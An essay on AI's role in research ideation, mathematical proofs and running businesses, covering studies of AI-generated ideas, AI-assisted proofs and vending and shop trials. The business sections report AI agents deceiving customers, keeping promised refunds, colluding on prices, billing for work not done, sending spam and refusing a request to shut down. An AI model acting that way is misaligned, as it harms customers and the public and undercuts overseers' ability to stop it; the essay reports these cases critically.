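For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a Stanford group recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers to write research ideas and to review both these and an AI's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. However, experts can be wrong about which ideas will work.

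Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out some of the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 19 from experts and 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

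| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure. The AI's final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

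Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. Once they had the results, they could see whether it worked, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some of the AI's plans were also impractical. Six called for human evaluation of the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic checks to save time and money. Si and colleagues found that leaving out those six projects didn't change their conclusions.

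Human judgement was also limited, since in most cases reviewers' scores before the work was done were only weakly related to scores afterwards. Among the AI's ideas, those that reviewers had found more exciting tended to excite them less once somebody had tried them. An AI might therefore not need to be very good to match experts at choosing between written proposals. The experts were better at proposing ideas that held up when tried, perhaps because they had a better sense of what would work in practice.

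These results cover only new techniques for prompting, the wording of instructions to a language model, because researchers could test those with few resources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also more than two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with 2026 models. The evidence on newer models is less direct, such as the reasonable first ideas from Opus 4.8 and the promising directions in Epoch's test. It suggests that newer models still produce ideas that look good, but it doesn't show whether those ideas work better when tested than earlier models' ideas did.

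Variety matters too, since a hundred good ideas are much less useful if they are nearly the same. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the spread of AI's ideas with the spread of ideas in papers written by people. It also cites research in which AI reviewers focused on technical soundness and gave less attention to novelty than experts did. An AI that used such a reviewer to choose among its ideas might pick sound but unoriginal projects.

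### Faster work on questions that people choose

AI companies already get a lot of use from agents that work on questions chosen by their researchers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

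OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 per cent of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

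Those two figures don't fit a simple division in which AI does the engineering and people do the judging. The agents usually failed at writing inference code, which is engineering, and usually succeeded at watching a training run, which takes some judgement about whether anything looks wrong. The familiarity of the problem may matter more. Training runs fail in ways that people have seen many times before, while a new research result may have no precedent.

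OpenAI's researchers set the tasks and the company estimated the agents' success rate, so the rise from 23 to 46 per cent is hard to interpret. It understates the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, but overstates it if researchers have learned which tasks agents can manage.

A fixed task avoids this problem. METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, used one in a small pilot, described in its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular use. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

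Both groups in this case were people working with AI, so the comparison shows how much the better model helped, but not how much the people contributed. METR also set the question, and the program's running time measured how good the answer was, so there was little doubt about what counted as success. Fable 5 might speed up work on the detector question much less, because a researcher there could spend days working quickly in the wrong direction.

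### Will judgement remain the bottleneck?

It is possible to read these results as evidence that research judgement will hold AI back for a long time. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, lean this way, though they call the findings tentative. They expect quick progress where success is easy to measure, such as making AI systems cheaper to run, but they don't think this will lead to an explosion of progress in general. They base part of their argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some of the steps get faster. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

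1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half of a project a hundred times as fast, the whole project goes only about twice as fast, because the other half still takes the researcher as long as before.

The strongest support for this view is that the agents failed even though they had money, time, tools, critical reviews and explicit instructions to explore. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to redesign the set-up after the early trials, it made some of the same mistakes, such as making sweeping changes based on a single example. More reasoning improved the agents' writing and their review of earlier research, but they still gave up on their ideas too soon.

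Amdahl's law doesn't determine how long the slow half will stay slow, however. Programming was once the slow part of much AI research. *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argued that AI could already automate it. Most of the people Clark meets at leading AI companies now program entirely through AI. AI's research judgement could improve in the same way, and some related skills already have.

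Kirgis and colleagues supported their account with Epoch's finding that Opus 4.8 and two other leading models couldn't improve at a board game after 30 attempts, even when they kept notes on what they had learned. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games in Epoch's board-game test. Learning from failed attempts is very close to what the research agents couldn't do. AI has also become much better at long games in general. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20 per cent, compared with an estimated 85 per cent for top human players.

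However, players soon find out who won a game. The disagreement is largely about whether AI can learn to do good research when nobody can quickly tell which research is good. Developers improve models partly by rewarding successful attempts, so they need a reliable way to recognise success. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof. For open-ended research, developers might use AI reviewers like the one that rejected every draft in Kirgis and colleagues' trials. But all of those drafts were bad, so we can't tell from the trials whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any draft.

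Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past experiments to predict how well a new idea would work. This would turn part of a researcher's judgement into prediction, much as a record of an art director's approvals could. It would be difficult, since even experts' ratings of a proposal did little to predict how it would turn out. It would also need many results, and each project in their study took about 100 hours of a person's time. If agents could carry out ideas reliably, they could produce those results with much less human labour. Progress in engineering might then help AI acquire judgement too, which would make the bottleneck temporary.

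Clark's newsletter, Import AI, is more cautious about the largest discoveries. According to a reply to a reader in its comments, there is little evidence that AI has the kind of insight that changes a whole field, but even if AI improved only at engineering, companies could work faster with fewer people. Researchers' jobs could therefore change a great deal before anyone knows whether AI can acquire their judgement.

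An agent with better judgement about experiments might still be unable to choose which question to study. If Nguyen had given the detector paper 6 out of 6, that would have shown that the agent could answer his question, but not that it would have seen on its own that a detector was worth building.

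## Mathematics after AI began proving major theorems

Finding a new proof is creative work by almost any definition. In 2026 AI systems began finding such proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This began in May, when an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős, as Williams recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Six months later a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

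The table covers five of the results.

| Result | Where the problem came from | Who found the key idea | What people did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture disproved (July) | A colleague suggested it to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, directed by Alpöge | Checked the disproof |
| 3SUM and shortest-path hypotheses refuted (October) | A model came to them from a task in cryptography | An internal Anthropic model, using published methods | Simplified and strengthened the proof |
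| Exponential time hypothesis refuted (October) | Two computer scientists proposed it in 1999 | Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Found a more elementary refutation |
| Pure quantum Yang–Mills theory shown to exist (October) | Half of a Millennium Prize problem | An OpenAI system, building on earlier human work | Accepted the proof but criticised its credits |
| Riemann hypothesis proved (November) | Alpöge had wanted to solve it since he was a student | Alpöge and Claude | Checked it, shortened it and began to explain it |

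Fable 5 worked on its disproof of the Jacobian conjecture during the World Cup final, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The exponential time hypothesis, which is more central to its field, held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices in them. OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations at almost the same time, as 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) reported. The website hosting Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper as mostly AI-generated, with human understanding of "some parts". By November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites.

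Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it successfully for decades without a proof that its equations define a consistent mathematical object in four-dimensional spacetime. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of this on 26 October, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind the proof. The other half of the prize problem, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

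### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that count is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

Alpöge's account, much of which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes a collaboration. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simpler setting and directed the work towards the corresponding situation in the full problem. Claude then supplied much of the argument, drawing on areas of number theory that Alpöge did not know well, and, he writes, "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November.

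Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have done this without him. That is plausible, but nobody has published a test in which the same model worked on the problem for as long without Alpöge. Without one, we don't know the size of the human contribution. On less famous problems it can be very small. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised by Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. (Quanta counts 377 results and Williams 706.)

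The written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of an ordinary paper he released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which each step of a proof is precise enough for a computer to check. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the length. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide written with three AI systems. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove them.

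### 3SUM and shortest paths

The refutation of the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses is easier to analyze. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list −7, 2, 4, 5, the answer is yes, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. A list of 1,000 numbers contains about 166 million sets of three, but you don't need to try them all. You can sort the list and then, for each number, work inwards from both ends to look for two others that bring the total to zero. This takes roughly *n*² steps for *n* numbers, or a million for a list of 1,000.

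The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two towns on a map. For each pair of towns, the textbook method checks whether going through any other town would shorten the route. This takes roughly *n*³ steps for *n* towns, or a billion for 1,000.

Researchers had found only small improvements to these methods, so many came to believe that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3 by any fixed amount. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about two years ago that calls both hypotheses widely believed, giving as its first reason that lots of people had tried and failed. The hypotheses mattered because researchers had linked many other problems to them, so that if 3SUM was hard, the problems linked to it were too.

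Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the saving reached 50 per cent. But the hypotheses ruled out any such reduction, so even a small one disproves them, and many problems linked to these two can now be solved faster as well.

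The method depends on a third problem, to which researchers had already reduced the first two. Imagine two towns with *N* people each and a much smaller number of clubs, *D*. You have a list of *N*²/√*D* pairs, each with one person from either town, and you want to know how many clubs each pair has in common. There were two obvious approaches:

- Check the pairs one at a time, which takes about *N*²√*D* steps.
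- Fill in a table for every possible pair, which takes at least *N*² steps.

Claude started from Don Coppersmith's fast 1982 method for filling in the table and left out the operations needed only for unwanted pairs. The resulting method takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps, fewer than the number of cells in the full table.

### Which steps were augmentation

The discovery was a case of automation because, according to the paper, the model was given a cryptography task and found the result without human input. The model relied heavily on earlier human work, including Coppersmith's method and decades of research linking the problems, but any mathematician would have done the same.

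Alman and Vassilevska Williams then improved the proof by removing its reliance on random choices, cutting unnecessary algebra, adding missing citations and extending it to a harder problem. Their paper is clearly better than the model's version, so people still contributed. The division of labour was unusual, though, because the AI had the idea and the experts refined it. We don't know how much the model would have improved the proof if asked. Others have since worked on explaining the proof, as in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026).

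Vassilevska Williams also ran a small experiment. She had thought of the same approach years earlier, and in 2023 one of her doctoral students wrote up their unsuccessful attempts. After seeing Claude's proof, she gave those notes and some published papers to two publicly available models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Each got the result in about an hour with only two prompts. Without the notes, neither managed the first step in three attempts.

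Each model had only one run with the notes, but the comparison is a rare direct measure of what a human idea adds. The public models succeeded only when given the idea, while the stronger internal model didn't need the notes. An insight that one model needs from a mathematician can therefore be unnecessary for a better model that arrives soon afterwards.

Other papers show more familiar kinds of augmentation. For *Competitive Random-Order Correlation k-Clustering* (2026), people formulated the problem and wrote the first proofs by hand. Claude and ChatGPT found gaps in the proofs, and repairing them led to stronger results, including a bound that fell from the fifth power of log *n* to the third.

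### Why a proof checker makes automation easier

A proof checker lets people use a proof that nobody has understood. After Alpöge's announcement, volunteers needed about a day to establish four things, listed in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct.
2. The 17 million lines compiled without errors.
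3. The code proved that statement and not a subtly different one.
4. Several independent checkers accepted every step.

Only the first of these needs much mathematical judgement, and experts had already vetted the statement before the proof existed.

A checker also makes it worthwhile to try many times. If an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts, and the checker will identify any correct proof. If the checking were done instead by a reviewer who accepted every correct proof but also 1 per cent of bad ones, on average 3 correct proofs and 30 false ones would pass, and somebody would still have to tell them apart. Developers can also use the checker's reliable results to train the next model.

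Formal checking also catches errors made by people and AI. The Lean version of *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026), a follow-up to the 3SUM result, exposed three mistakes in a draft.

But the checker verifies only that a proof establishes its formal statement, not that the theorem was worth proving. If a definition is wrong, a valid proof may establish something nobody meant, and *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) warns readers of this risk in its own Lean code. A written proof can also differ from the formal one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found this discrepancy in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow.

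### What is left for mathematicians

People still choose most of the problems. AI agents found the constructions and proofs in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), but its author chose the questions and which results to keep. *FPT iff PTIME for Homomorphism Problems on Sparse-Incidence and Bounded-Independence Patterns* (2026) includes a disclosure table that lists AI use as "No" for the research question and the approach, and "Yes" for developing the proof.

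AI has begun to choose smaller aims within a project. In August, Claude produced a partial result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic had posed the original problem, but a second copy of Claude wrote the brief for the agent that found the result. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* explains that the agent's assigned approach did not work, so it took one that the brief had not suggested. According to Anthropic, Claude then offered to write up the work and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognising that a by-product was worth reporting is a modest but real piece of directional work.

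There is less evidence on definitions and conjectures. In the *FPT iff PTIME* paper, GPT-6 Astra proposed the statement of one lemma, a minor theorem used to prove a larger one. This is a much smaller contribution than a conjecture that occupies a field for decades, as Riemann's did. It may also take years to find out whether an AI's conjecture is good.

People currently seem most needed for explaining results. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). In September, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil a great problem as a source of further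 advances. His example was Navier–Stokes, where a solution would have little direct use and most of the value lies in the ideas people develop while working on it.

AI is already helping with explanation too, as Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's shorter proof show. Neither settles whether mathematics needs a person to understand it. If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, somebody still has to learn from even a superb explanation written by an AI. That protects the activity more than the jobs, because one good explanation can serve every mathematician in the world.

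Giving credit remains a human task partly because AI has done it badly. The 3SUM proof came without many of the citations it needed, and the Yang–Mills committee made a similar complaint. Credit also involves responsibility, and although the paper on the August result names Claude as its author, two Anthropic mathematicians take responsibility for communicating it.

### Early-career mathematicians expect fewer chances

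Universities have traditionally rewarded mathematicians for being first to prove something. In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving similar credit for a "motivated explanation", one that makes an idea feel natural. Tao has also argued for putting less emphasis on being first to prove results and more on digesting them. These proposals would help only if universities hired mathematicians on that basis.

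Younger mathematicians are worried about their careers. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before OpenAI's large release on 6 October, and therefore before the Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs, so they might be more pessimistic now.

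The survey measured expectations, not job losses. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and some respondents may have had other reasons for pessimism, such as research funding. Still, if talented students leave mathematics because they expect no career, fewer people will be left to explain the AI's proofs, whether or not the students were right.

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, called that episode "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Professional chess survived because it has spectators. Mathematicians have few, so their jobs depend more on teaching and on whether somebody will pay for human understanding.

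### Fields without a proof checker

Forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Williams reports that expert forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. Their error is a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do, but it doesn't show that AI will progress as fast in other fields. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

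The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". Testability is a useful dividing line. Much of programming can be tested, as mathematics can, because a computer can run the code, though tests rarely cover everything a customer wants. Nobody has a test for whether a novel is worth reading, and the research agents that abandoned good ideas too early had no quick way to discover their mistake.

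The physicist Matthew Schwartz let Claude look for problems suited to its own abilities. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Claude found links between physics calculations and more than a dozen other fields, including ecology and population genetics. Many of the early results were technically correct and would have passed a proof checker, but they were scientifically unremarkable. Schwartz then worked with experts in those fields to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

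In much of science, checking an idea also takes an experiment, and a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. These are scientists' own estimates, and a longer backlog could contain more bad ideas. But the survey results fit the contrast with mathematics, where volunteers checked 17 million lines in a day.

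## Running a shop and advising business owners

No proof checker can verify a business decision, but the owner can eventually see whether the business makes money. That result may take months and partly reflects luck. Since 2025, several companies have given AI agents money and told them to make a profit. These agents get a goal without detailed instructions, so they have to work out what customers want and what to charge.

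### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by having it run businesses, set up their first shop, a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces the instructions, which gave Claudius a starting balance, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and message customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

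Claudius chose the stock and the prices. It was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful items, but it lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. When an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius sold the cubes at a loss. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get it free.

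Claudius also offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days. It once claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and red tie.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful phase with newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and compare suppliers' websites. It also had an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve its financial decisions. Weekly losses became rare, and Anthropic added machines in New York and London.

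Seymour probably deserves little of the credit. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up all the revenue. It approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it was a poor check on Claudius's mistakes. A simple rule that Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product helped more. People introduced that rule after seeing what had gone wrong, so part of the improvement came from human management.

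People also stopped some bad decisions. An engineer proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought in January, and both AIs were ready to agree until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law against onion futures. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced an employee as the new chief executive, so the project's overseers had to reinstate Seymour. In a trial at the Wall Street Journal, reporters had much more success in swaying the AI. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

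By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, thought people couldn't do much better than AI at running the office vending machine, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This is plausible, since a single fridge limits what any operator can do. But neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic has published results for a person running the same machine, so we can't calculate how much a person would add.

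Petersson suggests that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one and see where the AI fails. That would catch illegal contracts and forgotten orders, but it would be less useful for judging prices, because customers respond only to the price the real company charges.

### A simulated year of vending

A simulation avoids this problem by using invented customers. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found that two of the models tested made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed badly, for example after it misread a delivery schedule. The second version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a year with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is its average final balance over five runs.

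TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives scores of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version where three models competed with each other, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly eight times what Opus 4.6 earned, though an ordinary shopkeeper might earn far less.

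Some of the money came from behaviour that a real owner might not want. Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". It also agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water. In the August competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. The benchmark scores only the final balance, so this behaviour counts as good management.

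### A shop and a café with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to open a store there and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna's own post, *On Running a Real Business*, says that within 13 days it had started a book club and arranged to sell local artists' work. This is a good deal of creative and directional work, although *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) compares the shop to any other boutique with "mediocre home decor".

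By September only $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes press interviews with Felix, a shop assistant, who said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because that would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Still, he called it a "decent manager" and liked its flexibility about time off.

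In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but people prompted the decision. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. Luna was using Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that it has since moved to the much stronger Fable 5.2, so it may forget less now.

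Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Its AI manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000 and instructions to be profitable and friendly. It arranged electricity, permits and suppliers, and advertised for staff. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). In about a month it spent more than $16,000 and took in $5,700. Much of the spending could have been opening costs, but sales didn't recover. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, sales didn't cover the cost of running the AI. If each customer spent $10, the café would take in less than $100 a day, which probably wouldn't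 cover one barista's wages.

### When the AI chooses the business

In all these trials, people had already chosen a shop, a café or a vending machine. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) left that choice to the AI too, giving seven models a computer, $300 each and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, and most had been inactive for the majority of the time. Qwen 3.8 had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 had sent spam to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a web forum.

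Andon Labs began a more orderly version on 30 November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within a day and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Astra came first, with no sales and an average loss of $89.

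The business ideas were plausible. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a same-day service for funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost $503, and a next-day translation service. Few human founders make a profit in their first three days either. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. If each dollar brings one visitor and one visitor in 100 buys, a business has about an even chance of selling nothing on that budget. The trial is therefore too short to show whether AI can choose a good business.

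The table sets out who decided what in each trial.

| Trial | What people decided | What the AI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | The type of business, its locations and tools; in phase two, whether to approve each purchase | Stock, prices and discounts |
| Vending-Bench 2 | The type of business and the scoring | Stock, prices and refunds |
| San Francisco shop | Opening a shop, the premises and budget; the final word on dismissal | Brand, stock, prices, hours and hiring |
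| Stockholm café | Opening a café, the budget and the friendly style | Suppliers, orders and hiring |
| Bottleneck Labs | The budget and time limit | The business and how to run it |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | The budget, time limit and sales rules | The business, product and advertising |

In every trial, people also set profit as the aim and kept the power to stop the AI. Bottleneck Labs, for instance, cancelled the false invoices and closed the accounts. But Lichtenberg reports that another of Andon Labs' agents refused when a Fortune journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The refusal may have been right, since the journalist was a customer, but owners need a way to stop an agent without its cooperation, such as freezing its bank card.

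### Advice for entrepreneurs in Kenya

Most business owners are more likely to ask an AI for advice than to put it in charge. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such advice in an experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI adviser, built on GPT-4, that answered questions through WhatsApp, then compared the group's revenue and profits with the others'.

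On average, the adviser made no clear difference. But businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those that had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of about 3.5 per cent, which is hard to detect because small businesses' earnings vary so much.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and his co-authors attribute the split to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. An AI adviser typically offers several suggestions at once, and some can be sensible in general but wrong for a particular shop. Suppose a shopkeeper sells goods for $10 that cost her $7.50, and the AI suggests a 10 per cent discount to attract customers. Her profit on each sale would fall from $2.50 to $1.50, so she would have to sell two-thirds more to earn the same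 total profit. An owner who knows her margins and her customers would probably skip that suggestion and try the next one. Another owner might follow it because it is easy to carry out.

On this reading, AI made ideas easy to get, and the owner's judgement became the limiting factor. Claudius had a similar problem. Its customers gave it plenty of suggestions, and it was bad at turning down the harmful ones.

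Another possible explanation is that owners of stronger businesses had more cash to carry out good advice, or more room to recover from bad advice. The experiment randomly assigned the adviser but not the owners' judgement, so it can't separate these explanations. To test whether judgement made the difference, researchers could give some owners an AI that examines their accounts and picks one suggestion for them. If the weaker businesses then stopped losing money, the AI would have taken over the choice their owners were getting wrong. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, and a newer one might make fewer harmful suggestions.

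### Writing and ranking strategies

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found that language models could write and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. The study used material from a start-up accelerator and a competition for new companies.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, had language models and human experts rank 60 business models in each of two studies. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining evaluations from different models, prompts and assigned roles produced rankings close to the experts'. Pooling probably helped for the same reason as in the medical diagnoses. An owner who asks one chatbot once whether her plan is good doesn't get this benefit.

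However, investors back many companies that fail, so an AI that copied their rankings perfectly would copy their mistakes too. *VCBench* (2025) instead compares models' predictions of which founders will succeed with actual outcomes. Most of the nine models tested did better than its human benchmarks, which include leading venture capital firms. The benchmark removes names and other identifying details, but some models might still recognise a famous founder. Venture capitalists also have to persuade founders to take their money, which the benchmark doesn't test.

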